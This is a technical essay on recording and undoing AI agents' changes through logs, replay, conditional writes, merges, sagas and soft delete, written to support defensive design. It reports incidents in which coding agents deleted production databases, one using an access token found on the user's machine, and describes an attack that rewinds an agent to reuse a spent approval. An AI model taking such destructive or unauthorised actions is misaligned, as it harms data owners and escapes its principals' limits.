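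The database Redis can keep a log of all its operations. If someone deletes all the data with the command FLUSHALL, the Redis documentation recommends stopping the server, removing that command from the end of the log and restarting. This works only if Redis hasn't rewritten the log since the deletion. A rewrite replaces the log with the shortest list of commands that produces the current data, so a rewrite after FLUSHALL discards the commands needed to recover the deleted data.

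VoltDB removes older commands from its log after each new snapshot, according to its *Command Logging and Recovery*. The latest snapshot and the remaining commands are enough to recover from a crash, but not to undo a mistake made before that snapshot, because the snapshot contains the mistake. A team that wants to undo mistakes for 60 days has to keep a snapshot at least 60 days old and every command since.

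### What a correct replay requires

Replaying the log gives the right data only if the snapshot is consistent, the log covers every writer, the commands run in the same order, and each command does the same thing when repeated.

A snapshot is inconsistent if it mixes data from before and after a change. Suppose customer 7 has a credit of 100 and customer 8 has 40. The snapshot program copies customer 7's credit, then the agent moves 50 from customer 7 to customer 8, and then the program copies customer 8's credit. The snapshot holds 100 and 90, a total that is 50 too high. Replaying the transfer gives 50 and 140, which doesn't correct the total, and neither does skipping it. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2016) point out in *Fast Failure Recovery for Main-Memory DBMSs on Multicores* that databases whose logs have no before-images need a consistent snapshot to recover correctly.

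If a recorder logs only the agent's calls, restoring a snapshot and replaying the log will lose any changes that colleagues have made to the service since then.

Replay order matters for commands that don't commute, such as two that set the same status. Databases replay transactions in the order they committed. A recorder outside the service may be able to log only the order in which it sent the requests, so it should wait for each reply before sending another request that affects the same data.

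### Clocks, random values and generated IDs

Many commands depend on something besides their arguments and the stored data. The recorder can often make them repeatable by logging a result as well:

| What differs in the replay | Example | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| The clock | close_inactive(90) matches more customers a day later | The time of the original call |
| Random values | A voucher gets a different code | The code |
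| Generated IDs | A new customer gets number 31 instead of 32 | The ID in the response |
| The order of rows | "Close any ten open customers" picks a different ten | The ten IDs |
| Outside services | A currency service returns today's exchange rate | The original response |

MySQL's statement format deals with several of these. The log contains a timestamp, so replaying NOW(), which gives the current time, produces the original time. UUID(), which generates a unique ID, gives a new value on every run. MySQL's documentation suggests storing the ID in a variable first and inserting the variable, because the log then contains its value. This is impractical for a command that generates an unknown number of IDs. In the "mixed" format, MySQL logs the text of commands that repeat reliably and the row values for those that don't.

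Leaving out a command can change the IDs that later commands generate, even if nothing is random. Suppose the third command created customer 31 by mistake, the fourth created Bo Chen as customer 32, and the fifth added 20 to the credit of customer 32. Without the third command, Bo Chen becomes customer 31, and the fifth command adds the 20 to another customer's credit or to nobody's. If the log contains the original ID, the replay can assign Bo Chen ID 32 again or change the fifth command to use 31.

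Replaying logged results can also repeat the mistake. In the earlier example, a log of row values would include command 5's flag on customer 7, and replaying it would flag the customer again. The recorder should reuse times, codes and IDs, but let the service recalculate anything the mistake could have influenced.

When a command affects the outside world, such as by sending an email or making a payment, the replay should return the logged response without contacting the outside service.

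### An email store that rewinds, repairs and replays

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an email store that recovers from mistakes by the people who run it. For example, an operator might set up a spam filter badly and lose users' mail until someone finds the problem. The undo has three steps:

1. Rewind: the storage system restores the whole server, including its operating system, to an earlier state.
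2. Repair: the operator fixes the problem, for instance by correcting the filter.
3. Replay: the undo software sends the users' logged requests to the repaired server, which now handles the lost mail correctly.

A proxy in front of the mail server records 13 kinds of request, such as delivering or fetching a message. It records what the user asked for rather than what the server did, because restoring the server's original results would also restore the errors. Mail programs refer to messages by numbers that can change when someone deletes another message, so the proxy gives each message a permanent ID and translates between the two.

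The system partly handles decisions that depended on the mistake. During normal use, it stores a fingerprint of what each user saw, and during the replay it compares this with the new output. If a message that the user had read is now missing or different, the system puts an explanation in the mailbox. If the user later deleted that message, the system can cancel the deletion and let the user decide again. It also doesn't retry requests that visibly failed, because the user may have already worked around the failure. For example, a user whose folder name the server rejected has probably created the folder under another name.

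Brown and Patterson tested the system with a simulated peak load of 10,000 users. The proxy added 484 milliseconds to the median session for reading mail. They estimated that the log would take up 0.45 GB a day for every 1,000 users, most of it copies of incoming mail. Rewinding took almost ten minutes, mainly because the software copied files in a way that let the operator cancel the undo. The storage system's own restore function took eight seconds but could not be reversed.

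The replay was only 1.3 times as fast as the original activity, so a full day at that load would take about 18 hours to replay. During the replay, new mail waits and users can read their mailboxes but not change them. An agent's mistake discovered a week later would be very disruptive to undo this way.

### Repeating only the affected actions

Most of a replay is wasted if the mistake affected only a few later commands. RETRO, a system from 2010, repeats only the actions whose inputs have changed. Kim, Wang and colleagues, in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, designed it to repair a Linux computer after a break-in. RETRO makes regular snapshots of the files and logs what each program reads and writes. It then works as follows:

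1. The administrator identifies the action to remove.
2. RETRO restores the files that the action changed and replaces the action with one that does nothing.
3. It goes through the later actions that used those files. If an action's inputs are the same as before, RETRO skips it.
4. If the inputs differ, RETRO runs the action again and then checks whatever used its output.

Suppose an attacker, Eve, adds an account to the password file, and Alice logs in afterwards. Removing Eve's account changes the file that Alice's login read. But the login needed only Alice's entry, so RETRO repeats just the search for that entry, gets the same answer and does not rerun the rest of her session. In one test, an attacker changed the administrator's password. RETRO had to repair one process (a running program) when it compared inputs in this way, and 430 when it didn't.

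Shifting IDs were a problem here too. With Eve's account gone, the command that created Alice's account would have given her a different user number, so RETRO would have had to repeat Alice's entire session. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues made it try the original number first.

RETRO repaired the damage from all ten attacks in its tests. Six of the repairs needed no help from a person. In two, someone had to confirm that a login session belonged to the attacker, and in the other two, someone had to redo work by hand. One of those last two attacks was on the login program, and it affected every later session.

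The recording slows the system and takes up a lot of storage. A website for submitting conference papers ran 35% slower and produced 4 GB of logs a day. Workloads with constant small operations ran 89% to 127% slower and produced 100 to 150 GB a day. A spare processor core removed almost all of the website's slowdown. But repairs can be fast. One small repair took 0.3 seconds, and it took 4.7 seconds when the log was about 10,000 times as large.

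An agent's recorder could use the same idea at the level of tool calls. If 10,000 calls followed a mistake on record 7 and only 12 of them used that record or anything calculated from it, only those 12 need attention. The log would have to show what each call read as well as what it changed, and online services rarely report what a call read.

### Running the agent again is not a replay

A replay repeats the calls in the log. Many agent frameworks offer a similar-looking feature that restores the agent's own state, such as its conversation, to an earlier checkpoint and runs the model from there. The model then generates its calls again, and they may differ from the logged ones. Even with settings meant to make its output repeatable, small rounding differences in the hardware can change the text. Changes the agent already made in outside services also remain after the checkpoint is restored.

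*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that pays Bob $500. The agent generates a unique reference for the transfer, and the bank pays. Then a faulty reply from another service crashes the agent, and the framework restores it to a point before the transfer. The agent tries again with a new reference, so the bank treats the request as a new payment and Bob receives $1,000 in total. The reference should have worked like an idempotency key, but the restored agent no longer had the original.

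They tested this with the coding agent Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank. All ten runs with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. Bob could also cause the crash on purpose if he controlled the other service.

Restoring an agent can also revive used approvals. Suppose a manager approves one deletion, the agent carries it out, and an employee rewinds the agent to just after the approval. The agent again holds the approval, with no record of having used it, and the employee can have the agent use it on a different customer. This reuse worked in both trials when the service checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the service kept a list of used approvals.

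Some frameworks come closer to a true replay by storing the results of completed steps and returning them when the agent resumes. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five frameworks and found that no two behaved alike. LangGraph repeated completed work after a forced shutdown but not after a pause for human input. CrewAI reran completed steps, contrary to its documentation. A developer should therefore check for repeated steps by killing the agent's process right after a test payment and counting the payments once it resumes.

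The remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose, also called ACRFence, is a layer between the agent and its tools that logs every irreversible call and its response. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the log:

- If the call has the same purpose and differs only in details such as a reference or a time, ACRFence returns the logged response and doesn't repeat the call.
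- If the purpose is different, such as a payment to someone else, ACRFence blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the work.
- If the call would reuse a spent approval, ACRFence warns the agent beforehand.

Zheng and colleagues tested the attacks but not the remedy, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call. If the agent did owe Bob two payments of $500, for example, ACRFence might suppress the second. The log also has to be stored outside the state that the framework restores, or a restore will remove the same entries from the log as from the agent's state.

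### When to replay instead of using before-images

A before-image is far better for reversing a single wrong status on a shared service, because writing the old status, "open", back takes one request. Restoring a snapshot and replaying thousands of commands takes far longer, and nobody else should change the data in the meantime. Most online services don't let customers restore a snapshot.

Replay is preferable when a mistake has spread through data that the team controls. Suppose an agent loads a wrong price list into a private database, and later commands calculate thousands of invoices from it. Restoring the old prices leaves those invoices wrong, while a replay recalculates them. Replay also suits a test database that only the agent uses, because the log can easily record every writer's commands and the replay doesn't disrupt anyone else.

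Replay is also the fallback when no before-image exists, for example because an agent dropped a table or used a tool that the recorder didn't cover. The team can restore the snapshot to a separate database with no access to email or payments, replay the log up to just before the mistake, and read the old value there to use as the missing before-image. Because the live data stays in place, colleagues can keep working and nobody has to decide which later commands depended on the bad one.

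## Running the undo after others have changed the data

A supervisor may ask for an undo a day after the agent's mistake, when colleagues have already edited the same records. The undo should remove the agent's change and keep theirs. To tell the two apart, the recorder needs the after-image as well as the before-image. It then works as follows:

1. Choose the changes to undo, such as every call from one task.
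2. Sort them from last to first.
3. For each change, compare the current state with the stored after-image.
4. If they match, restore the before-image. If they differ, merge the versions where possible. Otherwise, leave the data alone and ask a person.

An undo that subtracts an amount from a credit doesn't need an exact match, provided that everyone else only adds and subtracts.

### Comparing before restoring

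Suppose the agent changed the status of record 7 from "open" to "closed":

| Status now | Likely explanation | What the undo does |
|---|---|---|
| closed (the after-image) | Nobody has changed it since | Writes "open" |
| open (the before-image) | Someone has already reopened the record | Nothing |
| disputed | Someone has changed it for another reason | Stops and asks |

A colleague could still change the status between the comparison and the write, so a single command should do both:

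```
UPDATE customers SET status = 'open'
WHERE id = 7 AND status = 'closed';
```

If the database reports that no rows changed, the status was no longer "closed" and the undo has overwritten nothing. For an online service that checks version tags, the recorder can save the tag from just after the agent's write and make the undo conditional on it.

The status can still match what the agent wrote even if someone has since changed the record, for example by reopening it and then closing it again on purpose. Comparing version tags would detect this, but it would also block the undo if a colleague had only corrected the phone number. A recorder can check both, and leave the decision to a person when the tag has changed but the status hasn't.

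Comparing many files takes time. *Aegis OS* (2026), a paper on a runtime for coding agents, reports that reading three copies of a 1,000-file project took 542 milliseconds. Skipping files whose size and modification time had not changed reduced a status query to 7 milliseconds. This shortcut misses an edit that keeps the file the same size if the agent also resets the modification time. A recorder could use the shortcut to list changed files but still compare the full contents of each file before overwriting it.

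### Several changes to the same data

Working from last to first matters when the agent changed the same field more than once. Here a colleague also changed it in between:

| Event | Status afterwards | Stored before-image | Stored after-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's call 1 | pending | open | pending |
| Colleague's change | disputed | | |
| Agent's call 2 | closed | disputed | closed |

The undo starts with call 2. The status is "closed", as expected, so the undo writes "disputed". For call 1, the status should be "pending" but is "disputed", so the undo stops. The record stays "disputed", as it would have been without the agent. Directly restoring the oldest before-image, "open", would have erased the colleague's change.

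Starting with call 1 would have gone wrong even if the colleague had not been involved. The undo would have found "closed" instead of "pending" and skipped call 1. It would then have undone call 2 and left the record "pending".

*Baseline* (2025), a paper on versioned data, proposes that undoing an old write should have no effect if there was a later write to the same place. This rule gives the right status here, but the recorder should still tell the supervisor, since the colleague may have chosen "disputed" only because the agent had set the record to "pending".

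Oracle's database can reverse chosen transactions in this way, from the last committed to the first. Oracle's *DBMS_FLASHBACK* describes four ways to treat later changes that depend on the unwanted ones. Suppose one of the agent's transactions closed customers 7 and 8, and a colleague then marked customer 7 "disputed":

| Option | Effect |
|---|---|
| NOCASCADE (the default) | Stops with an error and reports the colleague's transaction |
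| NONCONFLICT_ONLY | Reopens customer 8 only |
| NOCASCADE_FORCE | Reverses both closures and ignores the colleague's change |
| CASCADE | Reverses the colleague's whole transaction, then the agent's |

The last option is the most drastic, because the colleague's transaction may also have changed other customers' data. For an agent's mistake, the default is a sensible first choice. Oracle locks the affected rows and tables while it works, writes a report, and leaves the result uncommitted so a person can accept or cancel it.

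*Cassette-Editor* (2026) describes a simpler method for media projects that people and agents edit together. While an agent's run is active, only that run can change the project. If someone edits the project after an undo, the software keeps the undone steps on a separate branch, so the user can switch back if the undo was a mistake.

### Inverting a set of changes in SQLite

According to its documentation, SQLite's optional session extension can record changes as a "changeset", which contains the old and new values, and a program can invert the changeset to undo them. When SQLite applies the inverted changeset, it checks whether each row still contains the values the agent left there.

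Suppose the agent closed customer 7, deleted customer 8 and added customer 13. SQLite's *Constants Passed To The Conflict Handler* lists five kinds of conflict, which could arise like this:

| Undo step | What a colleague did in the meantime | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Reopen customer 7 | Changed the status to "disputed" | DATA |
| Reopen customer 7 | Deleted customer 7 | NOTFOUND |
| Insert customer 8 again | Gave the number 8 to a new customer | CONFLICT |
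| Insert customer 8 again | Gave another customer the same email address, which must be unique | CONSTRAINT |
| Delete customer 13 | Added an order for customer 13 | FOREIGN_KEY |

The program that runs the undo has to choose one of SQLite's three responses to each conflict. "Omit" skips the step, "abort" cancels the whole undo, and "replace", where SQLite allows it, overwrites the colleague's work. For the last conflict in the table, "abort" is safer than "omit". "Omit" makes SQLite keep all the changes there, including the deletion of customer 13, which leaves the database with an order for a customer who doesn't exist.

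The session extension also has a more compact format, the "patchset", which leaves out the old values and so can't be used to reverse changes. Neither format covers tables without a primary key, the column or columns that identify each row.

A changeset for a whole task can also omit a colleague's change. SQLite saves a row's original values only the first time the session changes it. In the earlier example with two calls, the changeset would contain "open" and "closed" but not "disputed", and inverting it would write "open". A recorder should therefore start a new session for each call.

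### Merging three versions of a text

A text file can often keep a later edit even though the file no longer matches the after-image. Suppose an agent changes the day in a delivery note, and a colleague then changes the contact:

| Line | Before-image | Agent's version | Current version | After the undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliver on Tuesday | Deliver on Friday | Deliver on Friday | Deliver on Tuesday |
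| 2 | Use the side door | Use the side door | Use the side door | Use the side door |
| 3 | Ask for Ada | Ask for Ada | Ask for Ben | Ask for Ben |

All three versions of the note are different. A three-way merge combines two of them by comparing each with the third, called the base. For an undo, the base is the agent's version. The program then decides line by line:

- If the current line is the same as the agent's, nobody has changed it since, so use the line from the before-image.
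- If the before-image is the same as the agent's line, the agent didn't change it, so keep the current line.
- If the before-image and the current line are the same, keep that line.
- If all three differ, report a conflict.

If the colleague had changed line 1 to "Deliver on Friday morning", all three versions of that line would differ. The program can't determine whether the colleague wanted Friday or was only adding a time to the day the agent had set, so a person has to decide.

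It is easy to choose the wrong base. In an ordinary merge, the base is the oldest version, and here that would be the before-image. But then "Friday" counts as a change that both of the other versions contain, and most merge programs keep such a change. The result is the current note, with the agent's mistake still in it and no conflict reported. Git's revert command avoids this by using the unwanted commit as the base. With the program diff3, which GNU documents, the base is the second of three file names:

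```
diff3 -m current agent before
```

A customer record can be merged the same way, field by field. Text is harder because lines have no IDs, so the program must work out which lines in the three versions correspond. Khanna, Kunal and Pierce showed in *A Formal Investigation of Diff3* that this matching can cause conflicts between edits that are far apart. In their example, a file repeats the same two lines many times. One person adds another copy of the pair at the top, and someone else replaces the last pair. The program may match the repeated lines so that the extra pair appears to be at the end, where it conflicts with the other edit. This can happen however many unchanged lines separate the two edits. *Analyzing and Evaluating the Behavior of Git Diff and Merge* (2025) describes the same problem in Git.

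Khanna and colleagues also proved that if one version changes only the beginning of the file and the other only the end, a single line between the changes that occurs exactly once in each version is enough to prevent a conflict. "Use the side door" is such a line. The guarantee doesn't cover files that each person has edited in several places.

A merge without conflicts can still be wrong. If the colleague had written "Ask for Ben, who only works Fridays", the undo would produce a note that tells the driver to go on Tuesday and ask for Ben. Mori and Hashimoto (2026) report in *On the Correctness of Software Merge* that some of Git's merges fall short even by purely formal standards. After merging source code, a team should run the program's tests before accepting the undo.

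The file can also change while the merge is running. *A Building as a Repository* (2026) describes software that lets agents propose changes to building designs. The software checks that the design is still at the expected version before it merges and again when it saves the result. If two edits overlap, it saves nothing.

### When the undo has to stop

Whoever resolves a conflict needs to see the before-image, the agent's version and the current version together. Leaving the decision to the agent is risky. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied what agents did when their own code failed after some of its changes to simulated online services had taken effect. In 30 of 143 confirmed cases, the agent's recovery did harm that remained at the end. Twenty of these recoveries repeated a change, four deleted unrelated data, and six made a new, incorrect change. In three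 cases, the agent emptied a shopping cart that had contained items before it started.

These agents were trying to finish a task and had no undo records, so the figures don't give an error rate for a recorder. But Trofimov and Novikov recommend limiting what a recovery may write, and a recorder can do this easily by restricting the undo to the fields listed in the undo records.

### Tests with later edits to files

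Some coding agents restore whole files without checking for later edits. Kiro's *Never lose your way* warns that going back to a checkpoint reverts every file the agent touched, including any later edits by the user or another tool. Wikipedia is more careful. Its "rollback" link, which reverts an editor's latest changes in one click, appears only next to the newest edit of a page, so it is not available for an edit once someone else has changed the page.

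Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways to undo an agent's edit to a file:

- Whole-file restoration writes the before-image back without checking anything.
- The unchanged-only guard writes it back only if the file is still as the agent left it.
- The three-way merge combines the versions and stops if the edits overlap.

They prepared four small test files, with plain or accented and other non-English characters and with either of the two common kinds of line ending. They tried each method on each file in four situations, which gave 48 observations. All four files gave the same result every time:

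| Situation | Whole-file restoration | Unchanged-only guard | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit erased | Deferred | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| Later edit on the same line | Later edit erased | Deferred | Deferred |
| Before-image could not be captured | Agent's edit withheld | Agent's edit withheld | Agent's edit withheld |

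"Deferred" means that the undo left the file alone for a person to deal with. Whole-file restoration erased the later edit in all eight cases that had one. It also restored the original contents in all eight, so it would have passed a test that only compared the file with the before-image. The merge in the second row would have failed that test, even though it did exactly what a user would want.

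### Git and SQLite

Waghmare and Sufi also ran six tools for Git and SQLite in 16 scenarios, each with two sets of text. Two of the scenarios only read data and changed nothing. The table shows the other 14, and each gave the same result with both sets of text:

| Agent's call | Situation | Attempted undo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | No complications | Soft reset by one step | Restored |
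| Commit | A merge was pending | Soft reset by one step | Merge markers lost |
| Commit | A colleague committed afterwards | Soft reset by one step | Removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's |
| Commit | A colleague committed afterwards | Check the newest commit first | Deferred |
| Clear the staging area | The whole file was staged | Stage it again | Restored |
| Clear the staging area | Only some of the edits were staged | Stage it again | Wrong version staged |
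| Create a table | No complications | Drop the table | Restored |
| Create a table | The table numbers its rows automatically | Drop the table | Empty internal table left behind |
| Create a table | Someone added a row | Drop the table | New row erased |
| Create a table | Someone added a row | Check for changes first | Deferred |
| Update a row | No complications | ROLLBACK | No effect, because the update was already committed |
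| Update a row | No complications | Conditional write of the old value | Restored |
| Update a row | Someone changed another row | Conditional write of the old value | Restored, other change kept |
| Update a row | Someone changed the same row | Conditional write of the old value | Deferred |

The third row shows the worst result for Git. "Go back one step" reverses the agent's commit only while that commit is the newest. Once a colleague has committed, the same command removes the colleague's commit from the branch's history and leaves the agent's mistake in place. The colleague's file was still on disk, so someone looking only at the files might not notice. An undo record should therefore identify the agent's commit by its ID.

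Dropping the table erased the new row, yet the database then matched its original state exactly. The conditional write, which used the same kind of command as the UPDATE for record 7, did better. When someone had changed the same row, the command matched no rows, so the later value survived.

### Drafts in closed browser tabs

Waghmare and Sufi tried several ways of recovering a typed draft from a closed tab, on five kinds of page. Chromium and Firefox gave identical results:

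| How the page handled the draft | Open the address again, all three browsers | Restore the closed tab, Chromium and Firefox | Restore the closed tab, Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text box, nothing saved | Nothing | Final draft | Nothing |
| Text box, saved for the current tab only | Nothing | Final draft | Nothing |
| Text box, saved after every edit | Final draft | Final draft | Final draft |
| Text box, only the first edit saved | First edit | Final draft | First edit |
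| Editor with formatting, nothing saved | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Restarting Chromium or Firefox with the same user profile gave the same text-box results as opening the address again. With a new profile, no drafts came back. The tests ran Safari on a visible desktop and the other two without a window, so the differences may not come from the browsers.

"Close tab" is therefore reversible on some pages and not on others, but its entry in the command log is the same either way. To treat the call as reversible, a recorder has to save the text itself or test the page.

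These experiments show that particular undo methods can fail, but not how often they fail in practice. Waghmare and Sufi picked the scenarios to test specific claims, and the test files were small and similar. The later edit always finished before the undo began, so nobody changed the data between the check and the write. They also wrote the backup, merge and checking code for the tests, so the results don't apply to any product's undo feature.

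### An acceptance test for a recorder

A team can use the same method to test its own recorder. *Always-On Agents*, a survey published in June 2026, found no shared benchmark for agent recovery. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which has appeared since, pairs each run that contains a fault with an identical run without one. In its main study, agents completed 84% of the fault-free runs, but recovered from the fault in only 47% of the cases where the fault-free run had succeeded. The fault was a lost reply from the service rather than a later edit, so a team still has to write its own tests for later edits.

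The first step is to define which state counts. Waghmare and Sufi compared Git's newest commit, staging area, files and merge markers, but not its timestamps. For a customer service, the list might include every field, the linked orders, the permissions and the dashboard count, but not the "last modified" time.

**2. The comparison needs its own check.** If someone changes something on purpose, the test should report it. When Trofimov and Novikov tried this, they found that their snapshot tool skipped large tables, so their comparisons of the shopping carts always showed no differences and would have passed any undo.

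**3. Doing and undoing each operation** should leave the state as it was at the start. The test should include awkward cases, such as a record with no status, a pending merge or a new file. According to a reply in *Clicking undo after agent finishes work deletes the file*, a thread on the Cursor code editor's forum, it was a known issue that undo sometimes deleted the whole file instead of reversing the agent's edits. Running this test on an existing file can catch such a fault.

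**4. Repeat with a later writer.** The starting state is no longer the right answer, so the test needs two copies of the data:

| | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's call | Yes | No |
| Colleague's change | Yes | Yes |
| Undo | Yes | No |

If the undo goes ahead, copy A should match copy B, which shows what the data would have been without the agent. If the undo defers, copy A should be exactly as it was before the undo started. The test should cover a colleague's change to another field, to the same field, and to something that depends on the agent's work, such as a row in a table the agent created. In the last case, the colleague can't make the change in copy B, so the undo should defer.

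The next test is to pause the undo just after it compares the state, make the colleague's change, and let the undo continue. Waghmare and Sufi didn't test this, but an undo that uses a conditional write should pass.

**5. Capture failure** This step repeats the test with the recorder's disk full or its access to the service blocked. The agent's call should not go ahead. OpenDev would fail this step because, according to *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, when OpenDev can't write to its operation log, it notes the failure and lets the agent carry on.

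**6. Count the outcomes separately.** Leaving out the cases where the capture failed, Waghmare and Sufi's file results look like this:

| Method | Correct undo | Deferred | Later work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-file restoration | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Unchanged-only guard | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Three-way merge | 8 | 4 | 0 |

If deferrals counted as failures, the first two methods would both score 4 out of 12, although only one of them destroyed anyone's work. If deferrals counted as successes, a recorder that never undid anything would score 12 out of 12.

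Some undos, such as the one that left the wrong version of a file staged, are incomplete but don't lose anyone's later work, so they need their own column. The recorder should also show the user which changes it didn't reverse. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, for example, doesn't restore files that are links to other files, and after a rewind it displays the number of files it skipped.

If an undo erases later work even once, that is reason enough to reject the recorder. The number of deferrals a team can accept depends on how many conflicts it has time to resolve by hand.

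## Handling actions that no stored record can reverse

An undo can be impossible even when the recorder has a complete and accurate before-image and nobody has changed the data since the agent's call. The before-image helps only if someone can restore the old state and doing so removes the harm.

If the agent posts a customer's unpaid balance in a public channel, the before-image records only that the message didn't exist. Deleting it restores the channel, but everyone who read the message still knows the balance. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message.

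Sometimes a service has no operation that writes the old state back. Weber, Wada and colleagues (2013), in *Supporting Undoability in System Operations*, studied this problem on Amazon Web Services (AWS). A client can only call the operations that AWS provides, so it can't restore its resources by copying a saved description of them back into AWS. If the description lists a deleted 100 GB disk, the client can create another 100 GB disk, but the new one will be empty.

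Reversal may also fail because the service won't reissue an old identifier. Weber and colleagues note that starting a virtual server doesn't exactly reverse stopping it, because the server may come back with a different network address. The before-image contains the old address, but AWS assigns these addresses itself. If a partner company's firewall admits only the old address, a server restarted with a new one can't connect.

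Lastly, the agent and its owner may lack the authority to restore the data. In February 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev, whose case Fortune (2026) reported, let the coding agent Claude Code manage his website's AWS resources through Terraform, a program that creates and destroys such resources from a stored list. The agent ran "terraform destroy" to remove some duplicates, but it was using an older list that included the live system. According to alexeyondata's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, the command deleted a database with two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic snapshots. AWS support found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account. Only AWS could restore it, which it did 24 hours after the deletion.

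### One call that deleted a company's database

Two months later, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* identifies the agent as Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 and puts the outage at 30 hours. The database was on a volume, a virtual disk, at the hosting company Railway. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's side of the story, including the request. Its main part was:

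```
volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")
```

This command log entry records exactly what happened and to which volume, but none of the data. The agent had been trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token on the user's machine that was valid for everything in the account.

Railway kept a volume for 48 hours when someone deleted it through the web dashboard, but deletions through the API, the interface for programs, took effect immediately. A Railway employee explained this difference to another customer in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a different volume. A developer who tested the undo in the dashboard would have wrongly concluded that the agent's API calls were reversible too.

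The call also made the volume's backups look unavailable in the dashboard. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, PocketOS at first thought Railway couldn't recover the database. Railway later recovered it. Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" for all customers, though Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy it used.

In both incidents, the command that deleted the data also deleted or hid the backups the data's owner relied on. A recorder should therefore keep before-images where the agent's credentials can't delete them. A team also shouldn't count on the provider's emergency copies, because a customer can't test them or know how long they last. Grigorev now runs a nightly program that builds a new database from the latest backup and queries it to check that it works.

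### Making deletion recoverable

The most direct remedy is to replace an irreversible operation with one that has an inverse. Weber, Wada and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Undo for Cloud Management via AI Planning*, did this with a wrapper around the AWS interface:

1. The administrator sets a checkpoint, and the wrapper records the state of the resources.
2. When a script asks to delete something, the wrapper only marks it as deleted.
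3. If the administrator commits, the wrapper carries out the deletions for real.
4. If the administrator rolls back, the software works out how to return to the checkpoint.

In one example, a script terminates a server that has a fixed network address. The rollback removes the deletion mark, starts the server and reattaches the address. It takes three steps because stopping a server also changes its connections to other resources.

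Undoing changes from last to first, which is normally the right order, can also fail on AWS. Suppose the agent raises the minimum number of servers from two to four, and AWS automatically starts two more. If the undo shuts down the two new servers first, AWS will replace them because the minimum is still four. The undo has to lower the minimum before shutting them down.

Weber and colleagues therefore used a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of operations leading from the current state to the checkpoint. It also prepares alternatives in case a step fails. The planner needs a formal description of what each operation does, which someone has to write and keep correct.

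Many services now offer recoverable deletion, usually called "soft delete". After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour recovery window to deletions made through its API (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* describes a seven-day recovery period, which customers can extend to 90 days or switch off. The feature also covers overwritten files, so it can supply a before-image that the recorder missed.

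The recovery window must be long enough for someone to notice the deletion. If an agent deletes a volume at six on Friday evening, a 48-hour window closes on Sunday evening, before anyone returns to work. But a service can't keep deleted data forever. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter on running large services, includes the requirement that services destroy data within a reasonable time after users delete it. The agent also mustn't be able to empty the recycle bin, because one more call could then make the deletion permanent.

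### Delaying the effect

Nobody can recall an email that has arrived, but a program can wait ten minutes before sending one, and cancelling it in that time leaves no trace. The delay helps only if a person or a program checks the email before it goes out.

*CoAgent* delays these actions until a specific event occurs, rather than for a set time. The system places its agents in an order and marks tools such as external mail and payments as unrecoverable. It refuses an agent's call to such a tool until every agent earlier in the order has committed its work. For example, one agent may be correcting a price list while an agent later in the order prepares a quote. If the quote went out immediately, the correction could make it wrong. Once the first agent has committed, the later agent can check the price and send the quote. Agents wait only to use unrecoverable tools and can do the rest of their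 work in parallel.

A developer can also find out in advance which operations need such treatment. In the 2013 work, Weber and colleagues built a checker that starts from a list of the properties an undo must restore. A team that resizes its group of web servers might list the number of servers but leave out their creation times. For each operation and each relevant starting state, the planner looks for a way to restore the listed properties from every possible result. If it finds none, the operation is not undoable. The checker worked through 1,330 such problems for 35 operations in 11 seconds. It can instead check a single operation just before that operation runs. This avoids rejecting operations because of situations that never arise, but it requires reading the current state each time.

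### Sagas and refunds

If an effect can't wait and has no inverse, the remaining technical option is a compensating action. Garcia-Molina and Salem gave this idea a general form in 1987, which they called a saga. A saga splits a long job into separate transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, and pairs them with compensating transactions, C₁ to Cₙ. If the job fails after step *j*, the database has run

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

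Suppose an agent arranges a training day for a customer:

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve a room | Cancel the reservation |
| 2 | Charge the customer $300 | Refund $300 |
| 3 | Book a trainer | Cancel the trainer |

If no trainer is available, the agent refunds the $300 and then cancels the room. Each step commits as soon as it finishes, so the room service doesn't have to keep its calendar locked for the whole job. But other people can see and act on the intermediate results. Someone else who wanted the room may have found it taken and gone elsewhere, and cancelling the reservation doesn't undo that.

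A refund differs from restoration in the same way. Suppose the customer has $1,000 in the bank. The charge reduces this to $700, the bank refuses an $800 rent payment, and the refund brings the balance back to $1,000. A test that compares the balance with the before-image would pass, but the rent is still unpaid and the landlord may charge a late fee. Restoration would have to undo the charge and everything that followed from it.

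*Revisable by Design* includes the proposition that once an agent has taken an action it can only compensate for, no better model, prompt or plan can remove the need to compensate. A better model might have avoided the mistake. Only changes to the tools or the order of work reduce how much compensation is needed. In the training example, the agent should book the trainer before charging the customer, so that there is nothing to refund if the booking fails.

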